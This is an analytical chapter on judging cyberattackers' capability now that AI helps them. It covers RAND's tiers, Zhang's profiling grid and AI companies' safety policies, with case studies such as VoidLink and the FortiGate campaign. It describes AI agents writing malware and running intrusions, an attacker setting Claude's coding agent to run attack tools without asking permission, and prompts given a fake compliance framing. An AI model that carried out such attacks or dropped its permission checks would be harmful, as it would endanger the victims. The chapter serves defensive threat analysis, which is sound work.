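If a good tool no longer identifies a skilled attacker, analysts have to estimate more directly what an attacker can do. "How capable is this group?" is too vague a question for that, because a group can be highly capable of one attack and barely capable of another. For example, five people who break into hospitals' computers and demand ransoms might be almost certain to steal some hospital employee's password this month, but have almost no chance of shutting down a national payment system this year.

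An analyst can't usefully assess capability without naming the actor, the effect it wants, the target, the period and the AI model the actor can use. The effect matters because reading one hospital doctor's email may require only a password, while encrypting every server in the hospital requires control of the whole network.

The target matters because, as Smith's net capability implies, a weak attacker can beat a careless defender. In the RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues asked experts how feasible various ways of stealing AI companies' research secrets would be for attackers of different strengths. The experts thought that even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords and misconfigured systems, or trick employees, because these methods rely mainly on the defender's mistakes.

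The estimate also depends on the number of targets. If the group has a 5% chance of succeeding against any one hospital and attacks 20 of them, its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, provided the attempts are independent. Two analysts who report 5% and 64% may therefore agree about the group's capability, with one estimating its chance against a single hospital and the other its chance against at least one of the 20.

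"By when" covers both how long the operation may take and how far ahead the estimate should hold. An estimate that runs to the end of next year has to allow for models that nobody has released yet.

RAND's 2024 report on protecting model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model, is a good example of defining the question first. RAND asked experts to score how feasible 38 attack methods would be in a single present-day operation against an average technology company with only basic security. A method counted as successful only if it directly helped the attacker steal the weights, so taking over a random company device with no useful permissions did not count.

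The weakness of RAND's definition is that the score also covers whether the attacker would be willing to go ahead, given the cost and risk. A low score can therefore mean either that attackers can't use a method or that they wouldn't choose to, and Smith wanted estimates to separate the two.

### Assess the actor together with its model

The assessment should cover the actor, its model and its scaffolding together, because the victim faces the combination. An analyst who rates only the people will treat a novice with a strong model like any other novice, and the defender will prepare for the wrong attack.

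Rating only the model doesn't work either. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes tests that add scaffolding and extra computing power, to assess the systems people are likely to build with a model as well as the bare model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats the result of a one-time test as a lower bound, since better scaffolding may later increase what the same model can do.

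Operator skill still needs its own entry. The person in the Talos logs who wanted to flood a website depended on the model for every repair, whereas a skilled programmer could have fixed the tool by hand. The two might have looked equally capable while the model was working, and a combined rating would not have shown that one of them would get stuck without it. Operator skill helps an analyst predict what happens when a provider closes an account, a model refuses, or the model makes a mistake that it can't find.

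A combined rating goes out of date with every important model release, even though people's own skills change slowly. A rating that omits the model goes out of date just as fast, but its readers can't tell. If the rating names the model and the date, readers at least know when to ask for a new one.

### RAND's five tiers

Many organisations already describe attackers with a scale from RAND's 2024 report. It sorts operations by what they are roughly comparable to:

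| Tier | People | Time | Budget | Infrastructure and access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Amateur attempts | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None beforehand |
| 2. Professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure |
| 3. Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access |
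| 4. Standard operations by leading cyber institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources |
| 5. Top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level infrastructure built over decades |

The tiers apply to operations, so one attacker can appear in several tiers. An experienced hacker who attacks strangers at random belongs in tier 1 for that operation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reused the definitions unchanged in 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its framework for managing catastrophic risks, uses RAND's matching security levels to specify how well developers should protect their most dangerous models.

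On this scale, headcount, skill, time, money and infrastructure all rise together. RAND knew this was a simplification and told readers to adapt the tiers to their own case. The simplification was reasonable in 2024, because an operation that needed ten experts also needed somebody to find them, pay them and keep them working for months.

AI lets an operation add labour without adding people. If "several" means three, a tier 2 operation has three person-weeks of labour and a tier 3 operation has about 130. One person whose AI agents do 130 person-weeks of competent work has tier 3 labour without recruiting anyone. A model can also supply some of the expertise that used to come from an experienced colleague. And money buys capability more directly when it pays for computing. The UK AI Security Institute found that models succeed at more cyber tasks when testers let them process more text.

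RAND's wording still partly applies, since a lone attacker whose operation is "comparable to" the work of ten professionals could belong in tier 3. But analysts can no longer infer the tier from the headcount, or assume that an attacker who matches one part of a tier's row also matches the rest. Each tier by definition includes the capacities of all the tiers below, yet a person with a strong model might write exploits as well as a tier 3 group and still give up after two days, with no infrastructure to fall back on.

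Some parts of the bundle should stay linked for longer. A model doesn't give its user a job inside the target company, legal cover from a government, or the power to intercept a country's communications. AI will therefore probably raise individuals towards tier 3 more easily than it raises criminal groups to tier 4.

### Zhang's six attributes

An alternative is to rate each attribute separately. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) does this with six attributes meant to describe both cyberattackers and people seeking chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. James Zhang wrote it as a master's student at Tsinghua University, mainly for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download.

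| Attribute | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (skill with AI) | Prompts existing products | Runs own copy of a model | Builds workflows around models | Alters a model's weights | Makes breakthroughs |
| Prior domain knowledge | None | Knows concepts, follows protocols | Can plan an approach | Works and troubleshoots alone | Innovates with intuitive mastery |
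| Organisational capacity | 1–4 people doing everything | 4–12, informal leader | 12–30, defined roles | 30–100, central command | 100 or more, institutional memory |
| Operational infrastructure | Publicly available | Restricted or institutional access | Own, purpose-built | Large-scale facilities | No such tier |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | $1,000–50,000 | $50,000–1 million | $1–10 million | Over $10 million |
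| Time horizon | Under a day | A day to a week | A week to a month | 1–6 months | Over 6 months |

This grid allows 12,500 combinations of answers, while RAND's scale has five levels. An actor can have plenty of money and no knowledge, or the reverse.

"Technical sophistication" here means skill with AI models, not skill at hacking. Zhang adapted its tiers from the STIX scale and checked them against university and online courses. The domain knowledge tiers draw on a standard model of how adults acquire skills and on studies of how much weapons work depends on tacit knowledge. Domain knowledge is the attribute closest to operator skill, because Zhang defines it as expertise an actor has "independent of what AI can provide."

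For organisation, Zhang relied mainly on a typology of terrorist groups that its author had applied to 254 cases from 1970 to 2007. The infrastructure tiers use the Diamond Model's distinction between infrastructure that attackers own and infrastructure they use through an intermediary.

The money tiers are based on what attackers have spent. Of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all cost less than $50,000. The September 11 attacks cost roughly $900,000 in 2026 dollars, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million on the programme that produced its sarin, a nerve agent. Zhang calls the highest tier preliminary because there is so little evidence at that level.

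Time has the weakest evidence behind it. For physical attacks, Zhang used 272 American terrorism cases, in which a quarter of the plots took 20 days or less to plan and a quarter took more than 285. For cyberattacks, Zhang used data from the security firm Mandiant on how long intruders stayed in a network before anyone discovered them, with a median of 14 days in 2025. Zhang acknowledges that the two datasets cover different phases of an operation. The length of an intruder's stay also depends on how alert the victim was, so it is a poor measure of the intruder's patience.

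Much of this evidence also shows what attackers needed before AI models could help them. It is a sound basis for describing an actor's money or staff, but a poor guide to how much harm an actor at a given tier can now do.

### The attackers in AI companies' safety policies

AI companies' safety policies specify which dangerous abilities in a model should trigger extra protection, so they also need to describe attackers. Zhang collected the descriptions of attackers in twelve developers' policies as of 21 April 2026. Google DeepMind's section on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons referred to "low to medium resourced actors". For the same risks, Amazon's policy referred to "a non-subject matter expert", which describes most people. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attacker. Magic, a small AI company, gave the most specific description, of a talented computer science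 undergraduate spending three months and $1 million on computing.

A tester can't design an experiment from a label like "low to medium resourced", because it doesn't specify who should take part, how long they should have, or how many attempts the model should get. Suppose a model completes some attack in 2% of independent attempts. An actor who can make five attempts has a 10% chance of at least one success, and one who can make a hundred has an 87% chance. A company could correctly report either figure for the same model, depending on which attacker it had in mind.

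Evaluations that assume different actors can't be compared because, as Zhang writes, each measures gain from a different baseline. If one company tests a model on undergraduates for an afternoon and another tests its own on experienced researchers for six weeks, a larger gain in the second test doesn't show that the second model is more dangerous.

The companies' current policies use different baselines. OpenAI compares the help a model gives novices seeking biological or chemical weapons with the help they could get from tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons compares a model with the best AI of 2023. When Google decides whether a remaining risk is acceptable, it considers what other publicly available models can already do. These rules apply to different decisions, but a reader could easily take all three as measures of the danger a model adds. In a hypothetical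 case, a novice succeeds 4% of the time with 2021 tools, 25% with models already public, and 30% with a new one. The new model adds 26 percentage points over the 2021 tools and 5 over the public models.

Zhang proposes that developers publish a full profile of the assumed attacker before they run a test, much as medical researchers register a trial before they see its results. Zhang argues convincingly that companies could still plan for different attackers, and that a common vocabulary would let outsiders see where they disagree. This answers the objection some companies may raise, that they shouldn't have to adopt the same threat model. Zhang found that major open-weight developers, including DeepSeek and MiniMax, had mostly not published such profiles. These developers need them most, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

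At least three of the policies have changed or acquired companions since the versions Zhang quoted:

- Anthropic's version 3.1 gave "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" as an example of who might make novel weapons. Anthropic (2026) revised that threshold in May, and version 3.4, in effect since July, refers to a "well-resourced team". A footnote explains that this could mean a programme with millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates from top international programmes. That is much clearer, though it still gives no headcount or time limit.
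- Google published version 3.1 of its framework on 17 April, four days before Zhang's cut-off, so the survey's quotations from version 3.0 were already slightly out of date. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, the new version adds a lower threshold for "significant" as opposed to "severe" harm. Both thresholds concern low- to medium-resourced actors, so Google refined the harm and left the actor as vague as before.
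- OpenAI (2026) published its new framework in May and said that the older one, from which Zhang quoted, remained the foundation. The new document's middle tier for cyberattacks refers to help for "small organizations" attacking "reasonably hardened targets". OpenAI has thus named a kind of target, but not how small the organisations are or how long they have.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists five versions of Anthropic's policy from 2026 alone in its index *Published company policies*. Anyone who cites the attacker that a company's policy assumes should therefore give the version number.

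### From a vague question to a profile

The question about the five extortionists can now take a usable form:

*Could this group, using any open-weight model released by 1 December 2026 and ordinary agent software, encrypt the patient records of one mid-sized hospital that updates its systems monthly and has nobody watching them at night, within 30 days of starting and before 30 June 2027?*

An analyst can give a probability in answer to a question that names the actor, the harm, the target and the deadline. Changing any of these may change the answer, and a colleague who disagrees can say which one is responsible. If the question is whether a group will attack a hospital's network and the group never tries, a test team with similar skills and resources could attempt the same attack on a copy of the network.

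The words "open-weight" matter because the group can retrain such a model to remove its safeguards, and no provider can watch what the group does or close its account. With a hosted model, the analyst would also have to estimate how often the safeguards would stop the group.

A profile then records what the analyst knows about the group. All the evidence here is invented:

| Attribute | Tier | Evidence |
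|---|---|---|
| Skill with AI | 3 | Leaked scripts connect a model to scanning software |
| Domain knowledge | 2–3 | Members planned two earlier break-ins, but ask each other basic questions about hospital networks |
| Organisation | 2 | Five people in a leaked chat, one of whom informally hands out work |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Servers rented from a host that accepts only vetted criminals |
| Money | 2–3 | Ransoms of $180,000, of which an unknown share remains |
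| Time | 3 | Earlier intrusions took nine and 24 days |

Zhang's grid has no row for the model, so the analyst adds one and enters an open-weight model with its safeguards removed, running in software that lets it execute commands and read the results. The analyst also records in plain words that the operators can run well-known attack kits without a model but have never written an exploit.

According to the profile, the group has enough money and patience for the job but lacks knowledge of hospital networks and the ability to write new exploits. The analyst should therefore focus on whether the model can supply those two things.

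### Do the tiers give false precision?

A sceptic could say that all this presents guesses as measurements. Groups with $49,000 and $51,000 are in different tiers for no good reason, while groups with $60,000 and $900,000 share one. Some of Zhang's boundaries also overlap, so a group of four people could be in either of the two lowest organisational tiers.

Zhang's worked examples further support the sceptic's case. One is a radicalised graduate researcher with little experience of AI beyond consumer products. That description fits the lowest tier of AI skill, but Zhang puts the researcher in the second, for people who run their own copy of a model. The other is a small criminal group that rents its infrastructure, but Zhang puts it in the tier for actors who own and control theirs. If the person who designed the tiers can misapply them, two analysts in different agencies will sometimes disagree.

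People may also add up numbered tiers, which would hide how the actors differ. The researcher's six tiers total 13 and the criminal group's total 15, so the two look much alike. But the researcher knows biology and has months to work, while the criminals have money, computer skills and a week at most. Zhang concludes that testers should give the researcher's stand-ins planning tasks and the criminals' stand-ins tasks that require looking up unfamiliar information.

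These are good reasons to treat the tiers as labels and to write down the facts behind them. "Five people, at most $180,000, no more than a month" is more informative than "2, 2–3, 3", and it remains useful if someone later moves the tier boundaries. Zhang's system allows a range when there is little evidence, and an analyst who knows nothing about a group's money should enter the whole range from 1 to 5.

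The objection is much weaker as an argument for returning to words such as "moderately capable". Those words have boundaries too, and each reader draws them differently. A colleague can easily correct a wrong tier when the evidence is beside it, as the errors in Zhang's two examples show.

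## Working out what part AI played in an operation

After a real attack, the analyst has to find out whether the attackers used an AI model and which parts of the work it did, whereas in a profile of a possible future attack the analyst can choose which model they have. If the analyst credits people with work a model did, the group will look larger and richer than it is. The opposite mistake makes its members look less capable than they are.

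In January 2026 a team of experienced researchers made the first of these mistakes and corrected it in public a week later.

### VoidLink

The case began on 13 January 2026, when Check Point Research, part of the Israeli security company Check Point, published *Unveiling VoidLink*. The paper described unfamiliar malware for Linux, the operating system on most cloud servers. The main part of VoidLink was an implant, a program that stays on a victim's machine and receives commands from a remote server. The implant could recognise five cloud providers, chose its method of hiding according to the version of Linux, and operated more cautiously when it detected security products. Its operator had a web dashboard and 37 plug-ins.

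The company described VoidLink's "developers" as having "a high level of technical expertise" in several programming languages, and thought they might be building a commercial product. It later acknowledged that it had at first thought a coordinated team built VoidLink over many months.

The developer had also left a server directory open to the internet. It contained source code and detailed Chinese-language plans for three teams, each working in its own programming language. The earliest plan, dated 27 November 2025, covered 20 weeks, while other documents presented the project as 30 weeks of engineering. Taken at face value, these files confirmed that a well-resourced organisation was behind the malware.

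But the researchers had been collecting new versions of VoidLink as they appeared, and the program was growing much faster than the plans called for. A test report from 4 December, a week after the first plan, showed a working program of more than 88,000 lines, an average of over 12,000 lines a day.

Other files in the directory explained the speed. TRAE, an AI programming tool made by ByteDance, automatically saves parts of the instructions it receives to files, which the developer had copied to the server with the code. The developer had given TRAE's agent a description of the design and a small existing codebase. The agent wrote the plan, including the three teams, and then apparently wrote the code one stage at a time. Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026), published on 20 January, concluded that a single person had probably directed all of it.

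### What the correction changed

The first assessment misjudged headcount, time and money much more than skill. Check Point Research still considered the developer capable. This person knew what such a framework needed, set strict rules for the code, and had the agent build and test it in stages. Most people on criminal forums instead ask a model for malware as if typing into a search engine, according to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026).

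The researchers also tested the method by giving the leaked specifications to a model in the ordinary version of TRAE. The model produced code that resembled VoidLink in structure and content, which supports their account of how VoidLink's code was produced. The test doesn't show that a beginner could have made VoidLink, because it skipped the design stage, where the developer's own knowledge probably mattered most.

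The claim of "one person in a week" also needs qualification. Cisco Talos found victims from as early as September 2025, more than two months before the first leaked plan. It believes those attacks used version 1.0 and the leaked documents describe version 2.0. If so, the week produced a major new version of something that already worked.

Even if one developer wrote VoidLink, more than one person may have used it in the intrusions. Cisco Talos linked them to a group that may have been active since 2019, and the group's operators had source code for some of VoidLink's modules. Nobody has published how many people are in the group, and Talos could not rule out that some of the activity was authorised security testing. By March, Check Point Research had dropped the word "likely" and was writing of "a single developer", but it gave no new evidence for the number.

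### Traces in the code

Before the exposed files corrected the estimates of people and time, researchers could already tell from the code that a model had probably helped. Sysdig's *VoidLink threat analysis* (2026), published four days before the correction, put the probability of AI assistance at 70–80%. The security company had noticed debug messages with the same format in every module, the name "John Doe" in template text, and a version number of 3 on nearly everything. It guessed that a skilled developer had designed the malware and left the routine parts to a model, which was a good guess but underestimated the model's share of the work.

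Other researchers drew different conclusions from similar traces. In *VoidLink*, an analysis for the security company Ontinue, Downing found numbered "phases" in the implant's start-up messages, with phase 7 missing and phase 5 used twice. Downing inferred that a model had written the code in separate sessions with little human oversight, since professionals usually remove such messages. But the file is on Check Point Research's list of samples, many of which appeared to be unfinished builds, and professionals leave debug messages in those too.

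Analysts drew opposite conclusions even from the comments in the source code. Sysdig took precise technical comments in Chinese as evidence of a human expert. Elastic Security Labs' *Illuminating VoidLink*, which covers a second leak of VoidLink code, describes the comments as typical of a language model because they explained things that no experienced programmer would need explained. Sysdig's argument looks weaker now that TRAE is known to have generated detailed technical plans in Chinese for the same project.

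A simpler example comes from Huntress' *Analyzing AI-Augmented Network Enumeration*. On 3 June 2026 an intruder logged in to a company's Windows server with stolen credentials. Within minutes the intruder ran a script that listed the network's users, computers and groups. Huntress, a security company, reconstructed the script from the victim's own logs and called it undeniably AI-generated, for these reasons:

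- Its title was "100% Working AD Information Gathering Script - FULLY FIXED", which suggests that someone had pasted errors back into a chat until the code worked.
- It still contained an example server name that the user should have replaced.
- It tried five methods of finding the network's main server, where a person would normally write one or two.
- It printed its progress in several colours and produced a polished web page summarising the results.

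The list as a whole is convincing, but its items vary in strength. People also paste code from forums without editing it, and the Huntress writer admits to liking coloured output too. The leftover server name is the best clue to how the intruder worked, because it suggests that nobody had read the script carefully. It doesn't prove that the intruder needed a model. Free tools could already map Windows networks, and the attacker used a well-known one later in the same intrusion to look for shared folders. The model's clear contribution was a script that no antivirus product had seen before.

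Code is the easiest evidence to get, because a victim often has a copy, but it is the least informative about which work the attacker did and which the AI did. By 2026 ordinary programmers were using the same AI tools, so a trace of AI may show only that the author worked as they did. The trace may also come from a public library that the attacker copied. An attacker can ask a model to remove telltale comments, and a skilled team can add some to look like a careless beginner.

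### Plans and pace

Planning documents can show how a project divided its work and whether the finished code followed a specification. VoidLink's code matched its specification so closely that Check Point Research had little doubt it came from those instructions. But the same documents were badly misleading about how many people worked on the project. This can happen even if nobody planted the documents, because models learned to plan software from the records of real companies and readily produce schedules for teams that don't exist.

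The pace of development is a useful check on such plans. An analyst compares the effort the software seems to have needed with the time it took, which requires a start date and an end date. The end date is often reliable. Someone had uploaded a compiled copy of VoidLink to VirusTotal, a public malware-scanning service, by early December, so the program existed by then. The start date usually comes from the attacker's own files, which may not include earlier work, as was the case with version 1.0 of VoidLink. A group can also finish its software in private and release it in quick instalments.

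A very fast pace is good evidence that AI was used, but it does little to show that a developer worked alone, because ten people with agents would also be fast. Analysts need other evidence of how many people were involved, such as messages between members or a record of who gave the agent its instructions.

### Prompt logs and account records

Records of what people asked a model to do are much better evidence. They can show who made the design decisions, what the model refused, and who found the mistakes. Talos, for example, used such logs to rate operating and development skill separately.

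Investigators get such records when attackers expose their machines or police seize them, and the records are often incomplete. Check Point Research had TRAE's saved instructions but not the full conversation. Sophos, another security company, found partly AI-generated scripts and a code repository on an attacker's device. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*, an essay on sources of threat intelligence, mentions a case in which the firm Gambit Security got into an attacker's private servers and obtained the standing instructions and permissions the attacker had given Claude Code.

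Attackers also lie in their prompts. The first instructions for VoidLink included a section on legal risk and compliance, which Check Point Research suspects was meant to make the request look legitimate. If a user claims to be a professional tester or a student, an analyst should treat the claim as part of the attempt to get an answer.

AI providers have their own records of these conversations. These account records can cover months of work and include users who never left a server exposed, so they are the best source for comparing many attackers. However, a provider usually can't see whether the code worked on the victim's network, or what the same person asked a rival's model. It also chooses which cases to publish. Google's threat intelligence group avoids part of the problem by comparing records from its Gemini models with evidence from break-ins.

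For a single operation, a well-preserved machine is probably better evidence than a provider's records, because it can hold the prompts for several models as well as the code and results. Account records come next. Plans and pace are most useful together, and traces in code should rank last.

### Models on the attacker's own machine

A provider has no records of a model that runs on the attacker's own computer. In August 2026 the South Korean security company Genians reported that Kimsuky, a hacking group that works for North Korea's military intelligence agency, had set up several such models. Genians had spent months studying logs from servers that the group used to control its malware.

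The logs contained traces of Ollama, GPT4All and Msty, three programs for running models locally. The pair of key files that Ollama creates when it first starts were present, so someone had run it as well as downloaded it. GPT4All had created a database that it uses to search a user's documents. The group had also collected software for building AI agents, a speech-to-text model, and Korean web tutorials on using language models in programs.

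Genians found no large training datasets or retrained models, and judged that Kimsuky was still researching how to fit existing AI into its attacks. The database shows that someone had connected documents to a model, but not what they learned from the documents. A group with these programs installed may use them every day or may have given up on them after a week.

The group used commercial AI services as well as local models, so TechRadar's *Experts warn North Korean hackers are increasingly using AI* is only partly right to present local models as a way for the group to avoid alerting AI companies. The same logs show a member writing a question in Korean about how to turn off a reporting feature in Microsoft's antivirus software, translating it into English and pasting it into ChatGPT. OpenAI could in principle have seen the question, though perhaps not who was asking. The group also used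 Cursor, a commercial AI programming tool.

Evidence can also survive in the files that victims receive. In *Kimsuky Uses the AI Agent 'opencode' to Create Decoys*, Genians examined documents that the group used in August to distract victims while malware installed itself. Four PDFs listed opencode, an open-source AI agent, as the software that created them. All four had the same creation time to the second, and some still contained the words "(temporary value)" where a real figure belonged.

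Together, those clues are strong evidence, but they don't identify the model behind the agent, so an analyst can't tell whether any provider has a record. Genians also counts PDFs made by an automated Chrome browser as a sign of AI. That is much weaker evidence, because companies have long used automated browsers to turn web pages into documents.

### Which evidence will last

*How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* gives three conditions under which attackers would probably leave hosted models: open-weight models become about as cost-effective, providers' safeguards become too restrictive, or most attacks no longer need the best models. The third already seems true of simple jobs like the Huntress script. But Kimsuky asked ChatGPT a simple question even though it had local models, so some attackers may stay on hosted services for convenience even after one of these conditions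 is met.

In early 2026, the quality of open-weight models was still deterring some actors from running them locally. One seller of hacking tools quoted by Check Point Research called doing so "more of a burden than something productive," an objection that weakens as these models improve.

| Evidence | Who can see it | What threatens it | Outlook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces in code and documents | Victims, investigators, anyone with the file | Attackers clean up, and models lose their recognisable habits | Poor for careful attackers, fair for careless ones |
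| Planning documents | Whoever finds or seizes the attacker's machine | Better operational security | Rare but lasting |
| Pace of development | Firms that collect samples over time | Fast work becomes normal for everyone | Fading as a sign of anything unusual |
| Prompt logs | Whoever finds or seizes the attacker's machine | Attackers delete logs or turn them off | Rare but lasting, even with local models |
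| Account records | The AI provider, and those it tells | Local models, and work split between providers | Good only while attackers prefer hosted models |

The sources most likely to last depend on attackers making mistakes or police seizing their machines. These sources, like Talos's logs, over-represent careless groups, so an analyst who relies mainly on them will underestimate how well careful groups use AI.

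### A procedure

Based on VoidLink, Check Point Research advised analysts to consider AI assistance from the outset and to make AI involvement their "default working assumption". The first piece of advice is better, because an assumption tends to go untested, and AI will soon be involved in so much software that its use will reveal little about the people behind it. A more specific hypothesis is more useful, for example that a model wrote most of the code and fewer than three people directed it.

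Before judging the tool's quality, an analyst should write down the main alternatives: a large team without AI, a large team with it, a capable individual with it, and a beginner with it. They should then list what would change their mind.

Evidence that a model did most of the work includes:

- agent settings, saved instructions or prompt histories from the project
- code that follows a detailed specification almost line by line
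- large, working additions at intervals too short for the known members to have written them
- confirmation from a provider that an account asked for the same code

Evidence that people did most of it includes:

- versions of the same code from before models could have written it
- records of several people writing and correcting the code over many months
- messages in which members hand out programming tasks and argue about the results
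- a nearly complete copy of the developer's machine with no AI tools on it

Polished code and tidy documentation belong on neither list, because good programmers and models both produce them.

Finding no traces of AI in a program is weak evidence that a person wrote it, especially if the attacker is careful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst starts with a 60% probability that a model wrote most of a program. Half of such programs contain recognisable traces of AI, and 5% of human-written programs appear to contain them. Finding traces raises the probability to 94%, while finding none lowers it to 44%. If the attacker is careful enough that only 10% of its AI-written programs keep traces, finding none lowers the probability only to 59%.

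The analyst should then answer separately for each stage of the operation, since a model may do nearly everything in one stage and nothing in another. Cisco Talos saw no sign that the people who broke into networks with VoidLink used AI tools during the intrusions, although a model had written most of the software. A finding on VoidLink could therefore read:

*One capable developer probably produced version 2.0 in about a week, using an AI agent and existing code. The operators do not appear to have used AI during the intrusions. The number of operators is unknown.*

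## Finding the operator's own skill

Once an analyst has worked out what a model did in an operation, the remaining evidence is about the people. Amazon's investigation of a Russian-speaking attacker is a good example of how to read that evidence. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (February 2026) describes how the attacker got into more than 600 FortiGate devices in over 55 countries in less than six weeks. FortiGate devices are firewalls made by Fortinet, and many organisations also use them for remote staff access.

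### The FortiGate campaign

Amazon saw no sign that the attacker exploited a flaw in the firewalls. The attacker scanned the internet for firewalls with publicly accessible management pages, then tried commonly reused passwords on those that required no second login step. Each firewall's configuration file contained recoverable passwords and a map of the network behind it. The attacker used these to enter victims' internal networks and, in several cases, take over Active Directory, the Windows system that holds an organisation's accounts. The attacker also targeted backup servers, which ransomware gangs often disable before encrypting other systems.

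The attacker had a lot of custom software, including a scouting tool written in two programming languages and scripts for reading stolen configurations, extracting passwords, managing connections and displaying results. AWS says this volume and variety would typically indicate a well-resourced development team, but concludes that one person or a very small group generated all of it with AI.

As with VoidLink, investigators could tell because the attacker had left the files on an open server, and the same files recorded where the attacker got stuck. Commercial models had written detailed attack plans with technically accurate commands, expected success rates and time estimates, but the attacker struggled whenever a network differed from the plan. The notes list repeated failures because the victim had patched the service, the necessary port was closed, or the vulnerability didn't apply to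 that version of the operating system. According to AWS, the attacker could not compile custom exploits, debug a failed attempt or improvise another way in. The final notes on one victim described its key systems as "well-protected". The attacker usually left targets with such defences for easier ones.

### Five ratings instead of one

Amazon did not combine all this into one grade. Besides the attacker's language and likely motive, it assessed five things separately:

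| Attribute | Amazon's rating | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Low to medium | Could run standard tools, but struggled to develop exploits or solve new problems during an intrusion |
| AI dependency | Extensive | Used models from at least two providers for tools, plans, commands and reports |
| Scale | Broad | Reached devices in dozens of countries over a sustained period |
| Depth after entry | Shallow | Failed repeatedly against hardened or unusual systems |
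| Operational security | Inadequate | Stored plans, passwords and victims' data unencrypted |

If Amazon had averaged these into "moderately capable", the rating would have misled both poorly and well defended organizations. A small firm with a reused password on its firewall needed to know that this attacker could take over its whole network, while a bank with patched systems and a second login step needed to know that the attacker would probably fail and leave.

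A single grade would also have hidden how much the attacker depended on models. The "shallow" rating describes this person using the models and software of early 2026, and it could change with better ones.

Amazon's list lacks one useful entry, skill with AI. Dependency measures how much someone relies on models, and a person can rely on them heavily and also use them well. Williams's *AI Autopsy* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the attacker was using HexStrike, a public tool that connects models to hacking software. Within eight weeks the attacker had replaced it with a custom system called ARXON, which passed data from victims' networks to DeepSeek and Claude and got back step-by-step plans. A companion program connected to many networks in parallel. CyberInsider's *Hacker used AI to breach 600 FortiGate appliances across 55 countries* adds that this program's logs covered 2,516 targets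 in 106 countries. That figure counts targets processed, not successful break-ins. The attacker had also set Claude's coding agent to run certain attack tools without asking permission.

A person who can set this up in eight weeks is not a beginner with AI, even if models wrote nearly all the code. The attacker would be at about tier 3 for AI skill and tier 2 for domain knowledge on Zhang's grid. Amazon's "low to medium" grade still looks fair for skill at breaking into networks, since CyberInsider notes that a separate investigation of the exposed server found the same technical limits. But that grade doesn't show how fast the attacker was improving.

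### What failure reveals

The FortiGate case suggests five things to examine when assessing the people behind an operation: how they respond to failure, whether they persist against a difficult target, which targets they choose, what they do with stolen data, and how well they protect themselves. Models can now contribute to each of these.

How an attacker responds to failure has lost more value as a sign of the operator's skill since February than any other indicator. On 1 December 2026 Microsoft published an analysis of an intrusion at an internet provider in which the attacker used CyberStrikeAI, an open-source platform whose AI agents plan and run attacks. It was written in China for authorised security testing. Decipher's *The Age of AI Framework Intrusions is Here* (2026) describes how the agent handled setbacks. When a probe of a database service failed, the agent changed a setting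 in the message from 26 to 28 bytes, raised the waiting time from six seconds to eight, and tried again. When the victim's network blocked direct outbound connections, the agent turned another compromised server into a relay within minutes.

The FortiGate attacker struggled with problems of this kind. Yet Team Cymru's *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage* found CyberStrikeAI running in January 2026 on a server that Amazon had linked to the attacker. Nobody has published what part CyberStrikeAI played in the campaign. With the platform as it stood in December, the attacker might have got past some of the failures in the notes without learning anything.

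Recovering from a failure is therefore weak evidence of skill, but failing to recover is still fairly good evidence against it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of skilled intruders get past a certain obstacle, and that 60% of unskilled ones do so with an agent's help. Getting past it then multiplies the odds that an intruder is skilled by only 1.5 (90% ÷ 60%), while getting stuck multiplies them by 0.25 (10% ÷ 40%), a much bigger change.

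The kind of obstacle matters too. An agent can find the right waiting time by trial and error because it learns at once whether each attempt worked. Trial and error helps less when the whole plan rests on a mistake, such as believing a database is valuable when it is a decoy the defenders planted. An operator who notices the mistake and changes course has probably contributed some knowledge of their own.

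### Persistence and choice of targets

Several days of repeated attempts against a difficult target now reveal little about the operator. They used to suggest a disciplined team, but AI agents can keep trying without a patient operator. Italy's national incident response team observed agents carrying out "complex and persistent tasks" in recent campaigns, as quoted in The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026).

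Months of effort against one well-defended organisation are more informative, but they are better evidence of money and intent than of skill. Somebody has to keep paying for the servers and the models, and has to think this victim is worth more than a hundred easier ones. Giving up quickly is also ambiguous, because a criminal who can earn the same from any victim has good reason to leave a difficult one alone. Amazon could treat the FortiGate attacker's retreats as a sign of weakness because the notes recorded attempts that had failed. Without the notes, the retreats would also have been consistent with a skilled criminal trying to save time.

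Software now does much of the work of finding targets, which is one of the two parts of choosing them. ARTEX is another Chinese-made platform of the same type as CyberStrikeAI. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) describes it as especially good at finding supplier portals, employee apps, old services and other systems that get less attention than an organisation's main applications.

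This makes target selection inside an organisation hard to interpret. In autumn 2026 an attacker used ARTEX against South Korean financial firms, a campaign that CrowdStrike investigated in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026). The attacker reportedly entered one bank through a service that brokers use to check the progress of loans (Coker, *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks*, 2026). Before such frameworks existed, an analyst might have inferred that the attacker knew how Korean lending works. But the attacker was mainly using ARTEX to discover vulnerabilities, so the software may well have found the broker service unprompted.

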